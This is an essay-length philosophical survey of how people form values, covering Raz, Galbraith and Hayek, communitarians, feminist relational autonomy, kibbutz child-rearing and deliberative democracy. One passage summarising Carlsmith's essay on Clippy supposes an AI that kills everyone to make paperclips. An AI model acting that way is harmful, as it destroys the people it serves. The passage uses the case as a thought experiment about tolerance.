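In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz thinks directing one's own life is part of what makes a life good, at least in modern societies, and not only a way to avoid mistakes. An autonomous person needs the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

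Raz uses two imaginary cases to show why the range of options matters. A man has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there, with enough food to survive. He can decide when to eat and when to scratch his ear, but nothing important. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Her survival depends on every decision she makes, so she can never think about anything else. Neither of them is autonomous, although nobody is giving them orders. People who value autonomy therefore have to make sure that everyone has worthwhile options, as well as leaving one another alone, because few people could provide those options for themselves.

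Raz limits his claim to societies organised around choice. Someone who cannot choose will fare badly where people find their own spouses, jobs and homes. He leaves open the possibility that some people in societies of arranged marriages have lived well. This limit makes his view more plausible, but it also means the view gives such a society little reason to change.

Raz also thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. A government may therefore support worthwhile options and discourage worthless ones, provided it respects people's independence. For example, it could pay for the concerts where Daniel learned to love jazz, on the grounds that jazz is worth loving. Rawls and Kymlicka want the state to stay neutral about which lives are best, so they would need a different reason to fund the concerts. On Raz's view, individuals still make the choice, but society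 greatly influences which options they have.

### Distrust of those who shape values

A liberal can also defend individual value formation without any theory of the good life, by distrusting anyone who has power over other people's values. Someone with that power can make others want whatever suits him, or can sincerely spread a mistake. The people he changes will probably approve afterwards, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that he used his power well. Since nobody can reliably tell in advance who would use it well, it is safer for nobody to have much of it. Mill adds that even an exceptional person may only point out the way to others, because the power to compel them would corrupt him.

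This argument best fits cases like the Chinese textbook reform that Cantoni and colleagues studied. But it can't rule out all power over other people's values, because parents will influence small children whatever the law permits. It supports having many limited influences on each person rather than none. It also applies to private power, because companies will still try to change what people want even if the state leaves their values alone.

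### Galbraith, Hayek and learned wants

Advertising raises a more general problem for liberals. If society produces people's wants, it is unclear why those wants deserve special respect. John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) argued in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, that economists can't justify production by pointing to wants that production creates. He imagines a man who wakes each morning to demons that give him a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. It would make sense to find him the goods. But if he had bred the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them up further, getting rid of some demons might help him more than buying more goods.

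Galbraith describes two ways in which production creates wants. People want what they see their neighbours buy, and companies advertise, spending about $110 billion on it in 1987 according to a later edition of his book. He concludes that wants which depend on advertising cannot be very urgent, since a hungry man does not need to be told that he wants food.

Suppose a family has ten wants and can satisfy all of them. A factory's advertising then makes the family want five new products, and it works longer hours to buy them all. It now satisfies fifteen wants instead of ten, but the share it satisfies has not changed. If it can afford only three of the new products, it owns more than before but has two unmet wants, where before it had none. Galbraith concludes that economists cannot simply assume the family is better off for having more.

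The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He accepts that people learn most of their wants from others, and thinks that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. Nobody felt a need for literature before it existed, for example, and schools teach children to enjoy it. He argues that if a want mattered less because other people had produced it, music, painting and literature would matter very little.

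This shows that we can't discount a want just because it has a social origin, and the same is true of values. Lena's compassion is no less important because her grandmother taught it to her. Evidence about imitation and upbringing is therefore not in itself an objection to liberalism.

Hayek's reply does not answer Galbraith's narrower point that it is circular to defend a product by citing a want the product created. A taste for Jane Austen that came from reading Jane Austen does not prove that her novels were worth writing. Her admirers usually cite something else, such as what the novels taught them about vanity. Someone could try to defend orange squash in the same way, but they would need more than sales figures to show that it improves people's lives. Both men therefore need a standard for deciding which learned wants are important, and neither provides one in this exchange.

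Hayek also denies that producers control what people want. Each producer tries to, but its rivals push consumers in other directions, and neighbours have more influence than any advertisement. He admits that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine people's wants. This concession makes respect for people's wants depend partly on how many independent influences they have had. Elsa heard only from the cult, and a student whose school uses a single approved textbook is a milder case.

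Hayek thinks that even if each consumer heard from only one producer, the example of other people would soon offset any harm. That is plausible if those people have heard from different producers, but if they have all heard from the same one, their example will reinforce its message. The households giving pigs for the feast reinforced the practice in this way, since each kept giving because the others did.

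### Communities that people can leave

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick describes a society designed to have many influences. He thinks people differ too much for any one community to be best for all of them, so he proposes a framework in which people may found communities on any principles they like and anyone may leave. A community could ban alcohol or require its members to share all their property, but the framework could not impose either rule on everyone. People would gradually leave communities that served them badly, so the framework would also test ways of life, much as Mill's experiments in living do.

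Chandran Kukathas goes further in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), where he compares a free society to a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration. He cares most about freedom of conscience, which means not having to live against one's convictions. He doesn't ask communities to encourage independent thought, and he would let them bring up children to obey, as long as they don't prevent people from leaving. He also denies that someone is unfree just because she would lose a great deal by leaving.

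The political theorist Susan Moller Okin objected that leaving a group is often hardest for those with the most reason to leave. In "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002), she points out that many traditional groups give girls less schooling than boys, marry them off young and teach them to defer to men. A woman of twenty-five with three children and no income may have the legal right to leave but nowhere to go, and her upbringing may have made leaving unthinkable.

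Okin adds that being able to leave gives people influence even if they stay. Suppose a brother and sister in a strict village dislike the same rule. He has learned a trade and could live in the city, but she could not. The elders have reason to listen to him because they might lose him. The right to leave therefore helps members most when they are already in a strong position.

People leaving can also make a community more uniform. The first to leave a strict village will tend to be its critics, as may have happened in East Germany before the Berlin Wall. Those who remain hear fewer objections, and their children hear even fewer.

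A state could make it easier to leave a community by setting a minimum age for marriage, paying for shelters and requiring schools to teach all children about other ways of life. Nozick saw that children would have to learn what alternatives existed, and that their own communities might not want them to. Liberal arguments conflict over how to teach them. The interest in revising one's values supports compulsory lessons, but distrust of the state, which Kukathas shares, counts against letting one authority decide what those lessons contain.

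A modest requirement might satisfy both. Schools could teach every child enough to earn a living elsewhere and make sure she knows that people live in other ways, without telling her which way is best. That would add to her parents' influence instead of replacing it. Some communities would still lose many of their young people and would consider the requirement a large demand.

### Boundaries in the long term

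Longtermists give significant moral weight to how present decisions affect the distant future, which can seem to conflict with individual freedom. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, discuss an extreme case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If people could cause a global disaster with weapons built in their garages, a government might have to watch everybody to prevent it.

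Yet Schmidt and Barrett also find reasons for longtermists to prefer freedom as a default. Entrenching any values for a long time is risky when nobody is sure which ones are correct. They think free societies are less likely to do this, and may be better at experimenting and making moral progress. A strong commitment to freedom might also reduce the risk of a totalitarian government that lasts indefinitely.

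These arguments apply Mill's point about fallibility and the liberal distrust of power to a much longer period, but the evidence for them is less extensive. Schmidt and Barrett cite research that finds more happiness in freer societies, and note that most rich countries are liberal democracies. But wealth may help to produce freedom as well as result from it, and modern liberal democracies have not existed long enough to show how freedom affects societies over thousands of years.

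In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how people and other agents with different values should treat one another. Clippy is an imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips, and kills everyone to use their atoms. Carlsmith points out that a powerful enough utilitarian who wanted only to fill the universe with the most efficient form of pleasure would have the same reason to kill everyone. He thinks decent people should differ from Clippy partly in how they treat those who disagree with them. Decent people give others' preferences some intrinsic weight, and respect boundaries around what belongs to others. He uses the term "meddling preferences" for wants about what other people do within those boundaries, such as wanting a neighbour to give up stamp collecting.

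To test this, Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their spare money making paperclips. By ordinary liberal standards, others have no grounds to interfere with their hobby. He then supposes they are unusually productive and gradually become the most powerful group, entirely by fair means. Everyone else keeps a secure and generous space to live in, but most of the future's resources become paperclips.

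A slightly faster growth rate would be enough for the group to end up with almost all the world's wealth. Suppose the group starts with 1 per cent of that wealth, and its holdings grow by 3 per cent a year while everyone else's grow by 1 per cent. After about 234 years the group would own half of everything, and after 500 years it would own more than 99 per cent.

Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but not the same kind of wrong as murder or theft. Other people could compete with the group for unclaimed resources, but its love of paperclips would not entitle them to attack it. He warns that if people accept more differences in values as grounds for force, there will be more force, unless everyone comes to have the same values. He extends this tolerance to AI systems whose interests matter morally, arguing that if they are peaceful and cooperative, having different values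 from humans is not enough to justify excluding them from influence over a society they share.

He also admits that liberal rules may not be enough, because people could obey every law and respect all property while love, joy and even consciousness disappeared from the world. People who care about these things would need enough power to preserve them. Boundaries protect Lena's freedom to value love, but they do not ensure that anyone will value it in a thousand years. A liberal who wants love to last therefore has a reason to persuade others that it matters, which means helping to form their values.

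Each person can have the last word about her own values only within limits that people have to settle together. Carlsmith accepts that nobody may torture a child, even in private, and thinks the same will apply to digital minds on a home computer if people learn to create them. He says that liberalism is not fully neutral and that setting these limits will require particular human values.

New technology may make those limits harder to defend. Utilitarians want to maximize welfare, so they can use almost anything that increases human power over the world. Liberals also need ways to stop others from using that power against them, such as locks, encryption and vaccines. Some writers on technology therefore worry that progress in AI will serve utilitarian aims better than liberal ones, and want inventors to work more on protective technologies. But these technologies do not always serve liberal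 aims. The encryption that keeps police from reading a dissenter's letters can also prevent Elsa's family from finding out what the cult is doing to her.

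## Can anyone form values without a community?

Liberals want to protect Lena's ability to form and revise her values, but she was not born with that ability. If she had grown up alone in a forest, nobody would have interfered with her choices, but she would have had no language for thinking about them. Communitarians start from this dependence on other people, though most of the philosophers best known for doing so have rejected the label. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Communitarianism*, Charles Taylor and Michael Walzer call themselves liberals and Michael Sandel prefers "republican". Alasdair MacIntyre wrote, "I am not and never have been a communitarian".

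### What the ability to choose depends on

In *Atomism*, Taylor (2012, first published in 1979) criticises the view that individuals set up a society to serve aims they already have. He traces this view to seventeenth-century social contract theories. His main modern target is Nozick, who thinks people have rights whatever society they live in, and does not make those rights depend on any duty to support that society.

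*Does Basing Rights on Autonomy Imply Obligations of Political Allegiance?* (2010) sets out Taylor's reply. Anyone who bases the right to direct one's own life on the ability to do so must consider that ability valuable. If it is, people ought to develop it in themselves and others. Most people can develop it only in a certain kind of society, so those who claim the right also have a duty to support such a society.

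Taylor's claim covers more than the physical needs of infants. To decide whether to become a nun, Lena needs words for what she would gain and lose, examples of women who chose differently, and neighbours who regard the decision as hers. Taylor thinks even a good family can't provide all this alone, because families can raise free adults only by drawing on a whole civilisation. This includes law courts, universities, newspapers and symphony orchestras, as well as the railways and sewage plants that keep the rest going.

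The argument is strong against someone who claims freedom as a right but does not care about what makes people free. Its weakest step is from valuing an ability to having a duty to develop it. People can respect musical talent, and think it wrong to break a pianist's fingers, without thinking that everyone must practise the piano. Kymlicka objects that hardly any liberal denies the claim about society. Nozick may have neglected it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Rawls wrote at length about the social conditions in which people acquire a sense of justice.

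It is also unclear how much Lena would owe her society if the argument is right. She may owe taxes for the courts and universities, but it doesn't follow that she must share her neighbours' view of pork. Taylor wants people to sustain a society that produces people who can choose, and such a society has to tolerate some of their choices.

### Discovering what one already values

Sandel's *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982) objects to liberalism's account of the person who chooses. Rawls had written that the self is prior to its ends. Sandel takes this to mean that a person could give up any of her aims and still be who she was, just as an owner could give up any of her belongings. But he thinks some attachments are part of who a person is. People think of themselves "as members of this family or community or nation or people", and mostly did not choose to be. A woman who loves her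 grandmother, for example, never decided to. If she asked herself whether to go on loving her, she would be examining who she is, and would have no neutral position from which to do it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, according to communitarians drawing on Heidegger and Wittgenstein, people spend most of the day following habits they never chose and start to deliberate when something goes wrong. Lena had eaten at her aunt's table for years before she had to decide whether to eat a slice of pork. Constant deliberation might even do harm. A marriage, for example, would not last long if the couple kept asking whether they loved each other.

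Kymlicka replied that a person can question any of her values without questioning all of them at once. Lena can ask whether she owes the village her loyalty while taking her compassion for granted. Later she might ask whether compassion for animals makes sense, while relying on her loyalties and other beliefs. Each time, she compares the person she is with another person she could be, who would also have attachments, so she never has to imagine herself without values. Liberals need to claim only that, in Kymlicka's words, "no end or goal is exempt from possible re-examination".

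Some attachments may be exempt even from this. The encyclopedia gives the examples of an Inuit person who can't decide to stop being Inuit, and of people who could give up their love for their mothers only at the cost of serious psychological harm. These examples are plausible, but they threaten liberal politics less than they first appear to. People who are free to reconsider their attachments don't have to do so, like the novice in his monastery. And discovering an attachment does not settle whether to act on it. A man might discover that his deepest loyalty is to his family's side in a blood feud and still have good reason to want the feud to end.

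### Goods that people learn from the inside

In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre argues that people can't fully understand many good things until others have taught them how to take part in an activity. He imagines an adult teaching chess to a bright seven-year-old who doesn't want to learn. The adult offers her sweets for playing once a week and more for winning. As long as she wants only the sweets, she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. But she may come to enjoy the analysis, imagination and competition that chess requires, and then cheating would deprive her of what she plays for.

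MacIntyre calls sweets, money and fame external goods, because people can get them in many ways. People can get the goods internal to chess only by playing chess or something very like it, and only those with some experience of such games can recognise these goods. He uses the word "practice" for a complex cooperative activity with internal goods and standards of excellence. He counts farming as a practice, but not planting turnips. A beginner has to accept that others judge her play better than she does. She can't start by inventing the standards, though she may later help to change them.

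This fits the experiments in which rewards turned a means into an end, and it gives Callard's aspirants a setting in which to acquire new values. It also explains why a person who chooses values from a list, without having lived by them, may not know what she is choosing. MacIntyre extends the point from practices to whole lives. He thinks people understand their lives as stories that began before they were born, within traditions. He describes these traditions as arguments about what is good, carried on over generations.

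The people who know a practice from experience also have an interest in thinking well of it. Elsa's cult had experienced members, standards of excellence and a good that beginners could not yet appreciate. MacIntyre admits that some practices may be evil, so a practice is not necessarily worthwhile. Most people also learn from several practices at once. A nurse who plays chess and sings in a church choir learns three sets of standards from people who may disagree about almost everything else. She depends on others for what she values, but not on a single community that agrees about how to live. Critics have raised this point against MacIntyre's ideal of a local community with shared ends, which seems ill-suited to large industrial societies.

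### Becoming a person

African philosophers have debated how far the community makes someone a person. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in a 1984 essay that "it is the community which defines the person as person", a line Ansah and Mensah quote in *Gyekye's Moderate Communitarianism*. By "person" he meant someone with a moral standing that an infant, though human, does not yet have. In his view, people become persons gradually, by taking part in the community's life and meeting its obligations, and they can fail to become persons.

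As evidence, Menkiti notes that people readily speak of an eighteen-year-old mathematical genius, but an eighteen-year-old moral genius sounds odd, because moral maturity seems to require years of living with others. He also contrasts the brief burial of a small child with the elaborate funeral of an elder.

The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye called this view radical and defended a moderate communitarianism instead. Horsthemke's *African communalism, persons, and the case of non human animals* contrasts the two positions by saying that people acquire personhood over time on Menkiti's view but have it automatically on Gyekye's. Gyekye agrees that people are social by nature, and cites an Akan proverb that someone who descends from heaven descends into a human settlement. But he holds that people are also naturally able to reason, judge and choose, and that the community helps them develop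 these abilities but does not create them. Akan speakers do say that a cruel man is not a person, but Gyekye takes this as a judgment of the man's behavior, and thinks the man keeps his claims on others as a human being.

Gyekye thinks these abilities allow people to stand back from the community's values and try to change them. He therefore makes room for individual rights, which he thinks Menkiti does not. Menkiti's defenders reply that he never meant to deny individuality. They read him as saying that the community provides the norms and material conditions people need for a meaningful life, and that becoming a person involves contributing to the community's harmony. If they are right, the disagreement is partly about the word "person", which Menkiti uses for a moral achievement and Gyekye for a status everyone has at birth.

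Bernard Matolino also criticizes Gyekye's position in *Radicals versus Moderates* (2009), disputing the line between radical and moderate communitarianism. The line is hard to draw because Gyekye, too, lets the community override rights for the sake of its most important values. How moderate he is depends on how often the community does this.

Unlike Taylor's and Sandel's arguments, Menkiti's view gives a reason to give some members' judgement more weight. If moral maturity comes with age and participation, a twenty-year-old who disagrees with the elders is more likely than they are to be wrong. But the strength of that reason depends on how good the elders' judgement is, and some old people in Lena's village could have spent sixty years repeating the same mistake.

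### From social origin to collective authority

Taylor himself warns against moving too quickly from what people are to what anyone should promote. In his 1989 essay *Cross-Purposes*, he distinguishes ontological issues, about what a person or society is, from advocacy issues, about which policies or ways of life to support. On ontological issues, atomists think that describing a society's individual members is enough to explain it, and holists disagree. On advocacy issues, individualists give priority to individual freedom, and collectivists give priority to the life of the community.

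People have combined these positions in every possible way. Nozick was an atomist and an individualist, and Marx was a holist and a collectivist. Wilhelm von Humboldt was a holist who thought people develop only through one another, yet he wrote one of the classic defences of liberty. The psychologist B. F. Skinner explained behaviour by the conditioning of separate individuals, but wanted to use that conditioning to engineer a harmonious society. So someone can accept that people depend on their communities without being a collectivist. Taylor thinks this dependence can still make some policies unworkable. For example, if a republic survives only while its citizens feel loyal to it, a government that undermines this loyalty may destroy the freedom it meant to protect.

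To get from the social origin of values to a right to control them, one needs another premise:

- People get their values from their communities.
- A community that gives people their values is entitled to decide which of them they keep.
- So a community is entitled to decide what its members value.

Evidence about imitation, schooling or life in East Germany supports only the first claim. The second is a moral claim, and it is hard to believe. Lena's grandmother taught her to speak, but that doesn't give her grandmother authority over what Lena says at forty. The second claim would also give the most authority to whoever had shaped people most thoroughly, so Elsa's cult would have more authority over her values than her parents do. And most people's influences conflict. Lena learned compassion from her grandmother and the custom of the proudest dish from her aunt, and the fact that both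 women taught her doesn't settle whose teaching should prevail.

A more plausible premise is that people would end up with better values if they formed them together. That would need evidence that groups do better than individuals, and the fact that people get their values from others doesn't show this. The economist Robin Hanson also thinks people get their values from culture, but he fears that cultures are getting worse. Even with good evidence, someone would still have to explain why the group's conclusion should bind a member who remains unconvinced.

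Taylor's distinction between convergent and common goods gives collective formation firmer support, but for a narrower range of values. A working sewer in Lena's village is a convergent good. Everyone wants one and it takes many people to build, but each household would be just as happy if it appeared by magic. A friendship or a festival is a common good, because part of what people value is enjoying it together and all knowing that they are. Nobody can keep such a good going alone. When eight of the ten households stop giving pigs for the feast, the two that love it can still roast a pig, but they no longer have the shared feast they loved. That is a real loss, and they can fairly ask the others to reconsider, but it doesn't entitle them to make the others carry on.

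### Communities that oppress

Like communitarians, the feminist philosopher Marilyn Friedman accepts that relationships make people who they are. But in *Feminism and Modern Friendship* (1989), she points out that communitarians' favourite examples are families, neighbourhoods and nations, where women have often had to serve and obey. A woman brought up to put her husband first may find that this duty is part of her identity, but Friedman denies that this makes it a genuine duty.

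The communitarian Michael Walzer thinks social criticism should appeal to a society's own traditions, and he gave Indian caste society as an example of one that might be just by its own standards. But many Indian thinkers regard caste as a legacy to overcome, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. This can be awkward for communitarians, because a society rarely has a single set of standards, and the people at the bottom have had the least say in which ones count.

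Friedman's alternative is communities that people choose, such as a circle of friends, a trade union or a group that meets in a city. A woman who doubts what her family taught her may find others there with the same doubts, and stop seeing her trouble as a personal failing. So a person usually escapes the influence of one community with the help of another, and seldom by reflecting alone. People have staked their lives on unions and political movements they joined as adults. Communitarians who care about shared identity tend to dismiss voluntary groups as too shallow to matter, which may be true of golf clubs but not of groups like these.

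Chosen communities also have problems. People choose friends by the values they already have, which can entrench those values, and not everyone is able to leave home to find better company. A chosen community can also be a cult, as Elsa's was. Whether a community is chosen or inherited therefore matters less than whether its members can hear from outsiders and say what they think of the community.

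### Relational autonomy

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, early feminist writers distrusted the ideal of autonomy because it seemed to praise a self-sufficient man who kept his feelings out of his reasoning. Later feminists wanted to keep the ideal, partly because they needed it to explain what is wrong with oppression. They developed accounts of relational autonomy, in which people govern their own lives through their relationships with others.

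Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, divides accounts of relational autonomy into causal and constitutive ones. On a causal account, good relationships and surroundings help people become and stay autonomous. On a constitutive account, a person's social position is part of what her autonomy consists in, much as having a spouse is part of being married.

Marina Oshana, who defends a constitutive account, describes a woman who used to practise medicine and now willingly lives under Taliban rule, where men decide almost everything for her. She has thought about this life and embraces it as a religious duty. Oshana denies that the woman is autonomous, because other people control how she lives and she could not resist them if she changed her mind. On Friedman's account, which is closer to the causal kind, the woman's choice to obey can be autonomous if she has reflected on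 her values and would hold to them despite some opposition.

Both philosophers have noticed something important about the woman, but they may be describing different things. Her values can be her own even if she can no longer live by any others. Oshana is right that this leaves her in a dangerous position. But to know whether she formed her values autonomously, we would need to know what happened before she accepted that position, including whether she had heard other views and what she would have lost by refusing.

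Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, argues that constitutive accounts can imply that people should act in ways that reinforce oppression. For example, if autonomy requires the respect of one's neighbours, and the neighbours respect only obedient wives, then a woman who wants to become more autonomous has a reason to obey. A causal account avoids this result because it treats respect as one of several things that help people think for themselves, so a woman may do without it if she has others. It also makes part of the disagreement between liberals and communitarians a matter of evidence, since researchers can study which kinds of upbringing help people think for themselves.

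### Growing up on the kibbutz

Few communities have tried as deliberately to raise children together as the kibbutzim, the collective settlements that Jewish immigrants began founding in Palestine around 1910. Members owned property in common and shared the work and the income. In most kibbutzim, children lived and slept from infancy in a children's house with others their age. Caregivers fed, washed and taught them, and the children visited their parents for a few hours in the late afternoon. At night, a member on watch listened for crying.

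The founders wanted to free women for other work and to weaken fathers' authority in traditional families. They also hoped to raise people who would put the group before themselves. Many founders were young socialists from Eastern Europe who were trying to pass on to their children values they had adopted by rejecting their own parents' way of life.

Communal sleeping was the first major part of the system that kibbutzim gave up. Mothers in particular wanted their children at home at night, and richer kibbutzim could afford larger family homes. By the late 1990s the practice had almost disappeared. Psychologists had also found signs that it was bad for infants. In a 1994 study, Abraham Sagi and colleagues compared infants who slept in children's houses with infants from other kibbutzim who spent their days in group care but slept at home. About 48 per cent of the first group were securely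 attached to their mothers, compared with 80 per cent of the second. The study covered fewer than fifty infants, and kibbutzim that kept communal sleeping may have differed in other ways. It also measured only the infants' attachment to their mothers, which is little evidence of the values they would later hold.

The parents' decision is more telling, because many of those who brought their children home had slept in children's houses themselves. The system had helped form their standards, so their rejection of it is stronger evidence than their approval would have been.

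In *Cooperation and the in-group-out-group bias* (2006), the economist Bradley Ruffle and the anthropologist Richard Sosis tested whether kibbutz members were more cooperative than other Israelis. They paired participants anonymously and gave each pair access to an envelope containing 100 shekels. Each person decided privately how much to take. If the two together asked for more than 100, both got nothing. Otherwise they kept what they had taken, and the researchers increased the remainder by half and divided it equally between the two participants.

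If both players take 50, each ends up with 50. If both take 30, the remaining 40 becomes 60, and each ends up with 60. If neither takes anything, each gets 75. But as long as the total stays within 100, each extra shekel a player takes reduces her share of the remainder by only 0.75, so she gains 0.25 and her partner loses 0.75. A player who takes little therefore cooperates at some cost to herself.

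Kibbutz members, whom Ruffle and Sosis had considered promising candidates for "universal cooperators", cooperated more when they knew their partner was also from a kibbutz. But when their partner lived in a city, they cooperated exactly as much as city residents did.

Kibbutz life seems to have contributed little even to that extra cooperation. Ruffle and Sosis conclude that self-selection largely explains it, meaning that people who were already cooperative were more likely to be in a kibbutz. An earlier version of the paper claimed that kibbutz socialisation damaged members' willingness to cooperate with one another. The published abstract makes only the weaker claim about self-selection, which is safer to rely on. A community can appear to have formed its members' values when it has mostly attracted people who already held them and lost those who did not.

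The game also can't show what the members valued. Someone may take less from the envelope because she cares about other kibbutz members, or because she expects them to take little and wants to be fair to them. In the second case, she might be just as fair to a city resident if she expected him to take little too, and the difference in her behaviour would come from her beliefs about her partners.

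## Does public deliberation improve the values people hold?

Living together did not make kibbutz members more generous towards city residents. Defenders of the deliberative view instead put their hopes in reasoning together as equals. The political scientist James Fishkin (2025) claims in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical* that meetings held for this purpose can reduce polarisation and deepen people's judgement. It is harder to find out whether they also improve people's values, because organisers mostly ask participants about policies.

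### The market and the forum

Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, contrasts two ideas of politics. In the first, politics works like a market. Citizens have fixed preferences and express them by voting in private, and a rule combines them. In the second, politics is a forum where citizens argue in public about what would be good for everyone, and their preferences may change in the process.

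A shopper who chooses orange squash over tea mainly affects himself, so nobody needs to ask why he wants it. A voter also chooses for other people, who can fairly object if he votes out of spite or because he has talked himself out of wanting what he could not get. Elster thinks counting votes might be enough if people harmed one another only by treading on toes or dumping rubbish next door. But politics also has to create justice, and he doubts that adding up unexamined preferences can do this.

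He takes the idea of the forum from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and finds two premises in it. One is that people cannot use purely selfish arguments in a public debate. Suppose the ten households in Lena's village meet to discuss the pig feast. The butcher can't defend the feast by saying that he earns money from it, so he says that it holds the village together. The other premise, a psychological one, is that someone who keeps appealing to the common good will eventually come to care about it.

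Elster is sympathetic but doubts that this works reliably. The butcher may sincerely persuade himself that villages without a feast fall apart, but that would only give him a convenient new belief to support what he already wanted. Or he may start to care about the village only because it is uncomfortable to say one thing and want another. That would make him less selfish, but the change would resemble the fox's change of mind about the grapes more than a response to reasons.

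Discussion also has to end at some point, and people who still disagree then have to vote, so discussion can add to voting but never replace it. Elster also warns that a little discussion can be worse than none if it persuades only some people to act for the common good. For example, if four households agree to graze fewer pigs on the common and the other six take over the grass, those four are poorer and the common is no better off.

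### Who has to be heard?

Habermas set out rules for a fair discussion in *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983). Anyone who can speak and act may take part. Everyone may question or introduce any claim, and express their attitudes, wishes and needs. No pressure from inside or outside the discussion may stop people from using these rights. Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept the foreseeable consequences of everyone following it.

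No real meeting fully satisfies these rules, but Habermas thinks people rely on them whenever they argue seriously. For example, if the elders locked the doubters out and then said they had convinced the village, they would be misusing the word "convinced".

Habermas distinguishes questions of justice, which concern rules that everyone must follow, from questions about what makes a life good. A fair discussion might settle whether a household must give a pig. Lena's neighbours could also help her think about how much compassion should matter in her own life, but he would not expect everyone to agree on the answer. So he offers a test for shared norms, and only indirectly a way to improve personal values.

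In *Moral Progress* (2021), Philip Kitcher gives a collective method for both. He thinks people make moral progress by solving problems, in the way that doctors make progress without having a picture of perfect health. The process starts when someone complains about how others treat her. To find out whether the complaint is justified, people should ask what they would conclude in a conversation that met three conditions:

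- It includes the viewpoint of everyone the matter affects.
- Participants use the best information available and do not rely on beliefs known to be false.
- They are mutually engaged, meaning that each takes the others' wants seriously and looks for an outcome that all of them can live with.

Kitcher's main historical cases are the abolition of slavery, the widening of women's opportunities and the acceptance of same-sex love. In each case, people long ignored complaints that now seem obviously justified. Sometimes those with power refused to listen, and sometimes the victims had learned to accept their position and did not complain, much as Jayamma accepted her wage at the brick kiln. Kitcher therefore wants societies to look for complaints actively rather than leave it to luck whether anyone hears them.

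The third condition is the most demanding, because someone who enters the conversation wanting an outcome that everyone can live with already has a fairly admirable value. A slaveholder who thought he owed nothing to the people he enslaved would fail the condition before anyone spoke. So Kitcher's method may work best among the people who need it least. The first condition is also incomplete until someone decides whose viewpoint counts. Lena would say that the feast affects the pigs, but her aunt would find it absurd to appoint somebody to speak for them. People can't settle this through conversation without first deciding who takes part in it.

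### When the powerful discuss among themselves

In April 1791, the British House of Commons debated a motion to end the slave trade and rejected it by 163 votes to 88. The members had heard the moral arguments. The House included owners of Caribbean plantations but none of the people those owners had enslaved.

Campaigners outside Parliament gave up sugar grown by enslaved people, and in 1792 they sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures. The Commons voted that year to end the slave trade gradually, but Britain did not end it until 1807, and slavery continued in the colonies. Around Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica stopped work, and many of them revolted. In 1833, Parliament passed an act to abolish slavery in most of the empire.

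The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson examined this history in her lecture *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014). She thinks that people who hold power over others tend to reason badly about whether they should have it, because they benefit from the mistake and rarely have to answer to those it harms. Discussing the question among themselves does little to correct this bias, because they share it. Anderson argues that much of the correction came instead from contention, by which she means the ways people press claims against others, from petitions and boycotts to strikes and revolts. Contention makes a claim harder to ignore. It can also serve as evidence, since defenders of slavery who described enslaved people as contented had trouble explaining a revolt.

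Parliament's vote to abolish slavery does not prove that its members' values had changed. They may have feared the cost of suppressing another revolt, and a reform in 1832 had changed who could vote and which towns had seats. The act compensated the slaveholders but not the people they had enslaved. The petitions and the sugar boycott are better evidence that values had changed, at least among the public. Most of the people who took part had nothing to gain, and the boycotters gave up something they liked.

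Anderson also treats emancipation as what Mill called an "experiment in living." Slaveholders had predicted that free people would not work the land, and after emancipation everyone could see whether they did. This tested a factual belief, but one that many people had used to avoid the moral question.

Strikes and revolts break Habermas's rule against pressure, which is a problem for defenders of deliberation. Elster notes more generally that if free discussion is possible only after domination has ended, discussion may not be able to end it, and people may first need irony, eloquence or even propaganda. But pressure also serves bad causes, since a mob can force a claim onto the agenda as effectively as a boycott can. Protest is therefore more plausibly a way for people to enter the deliberation than a replacement for it. Kitcher's conditions then help to judge whether the protesters' claim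 deserves to succeed.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Deliberation may help a group even if its members go on wanting different things. The preferences of Lena, her cousin and her aunt form a circle, so that whichever dish they pick, two of the three would rather have another. Suppose they talk about it, and only the aunt changes her ranking:

| | Before the conversation | After the conversation |
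|---|---|---|
| Lena | lentils > fish > roast | lentils > fish > roast |
| Cousin | fish > roast > lentils | fish > roast > lentils |
| Aunt | roast > lentils > fish | roast > fish > lentils |

At first the aunt thought a family should either feast or fast, and fish seemed to her to be neither. During the conversation she comes to see the dishes as the others do, on a scale from least to most meaty. The roast is still her favourite, but she now prefers fish to lentils because it is closer to the roast. Fish now beats each of the other dishes by two votes to one, because the cousin and the aunt prefer it to lentils, and Lena and the cousin prefer it to the roast. The majority preferences no longer form a circle, although nobody's first choice has changed.

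The new rankings are single-peaked, which means the options can be placed along one line so that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. When everyone's preferences fit the same line, majority voting doesn't produce a circle. With an odd number of voters, the winner is the favourite of the person in the middle. The aunt's old ranking did not fit because she put the middle dish last.

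In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues tested whether real discussions have this effect, using deliberative polls, which Fishkin helped develop. Organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small moderated groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the original questions again.

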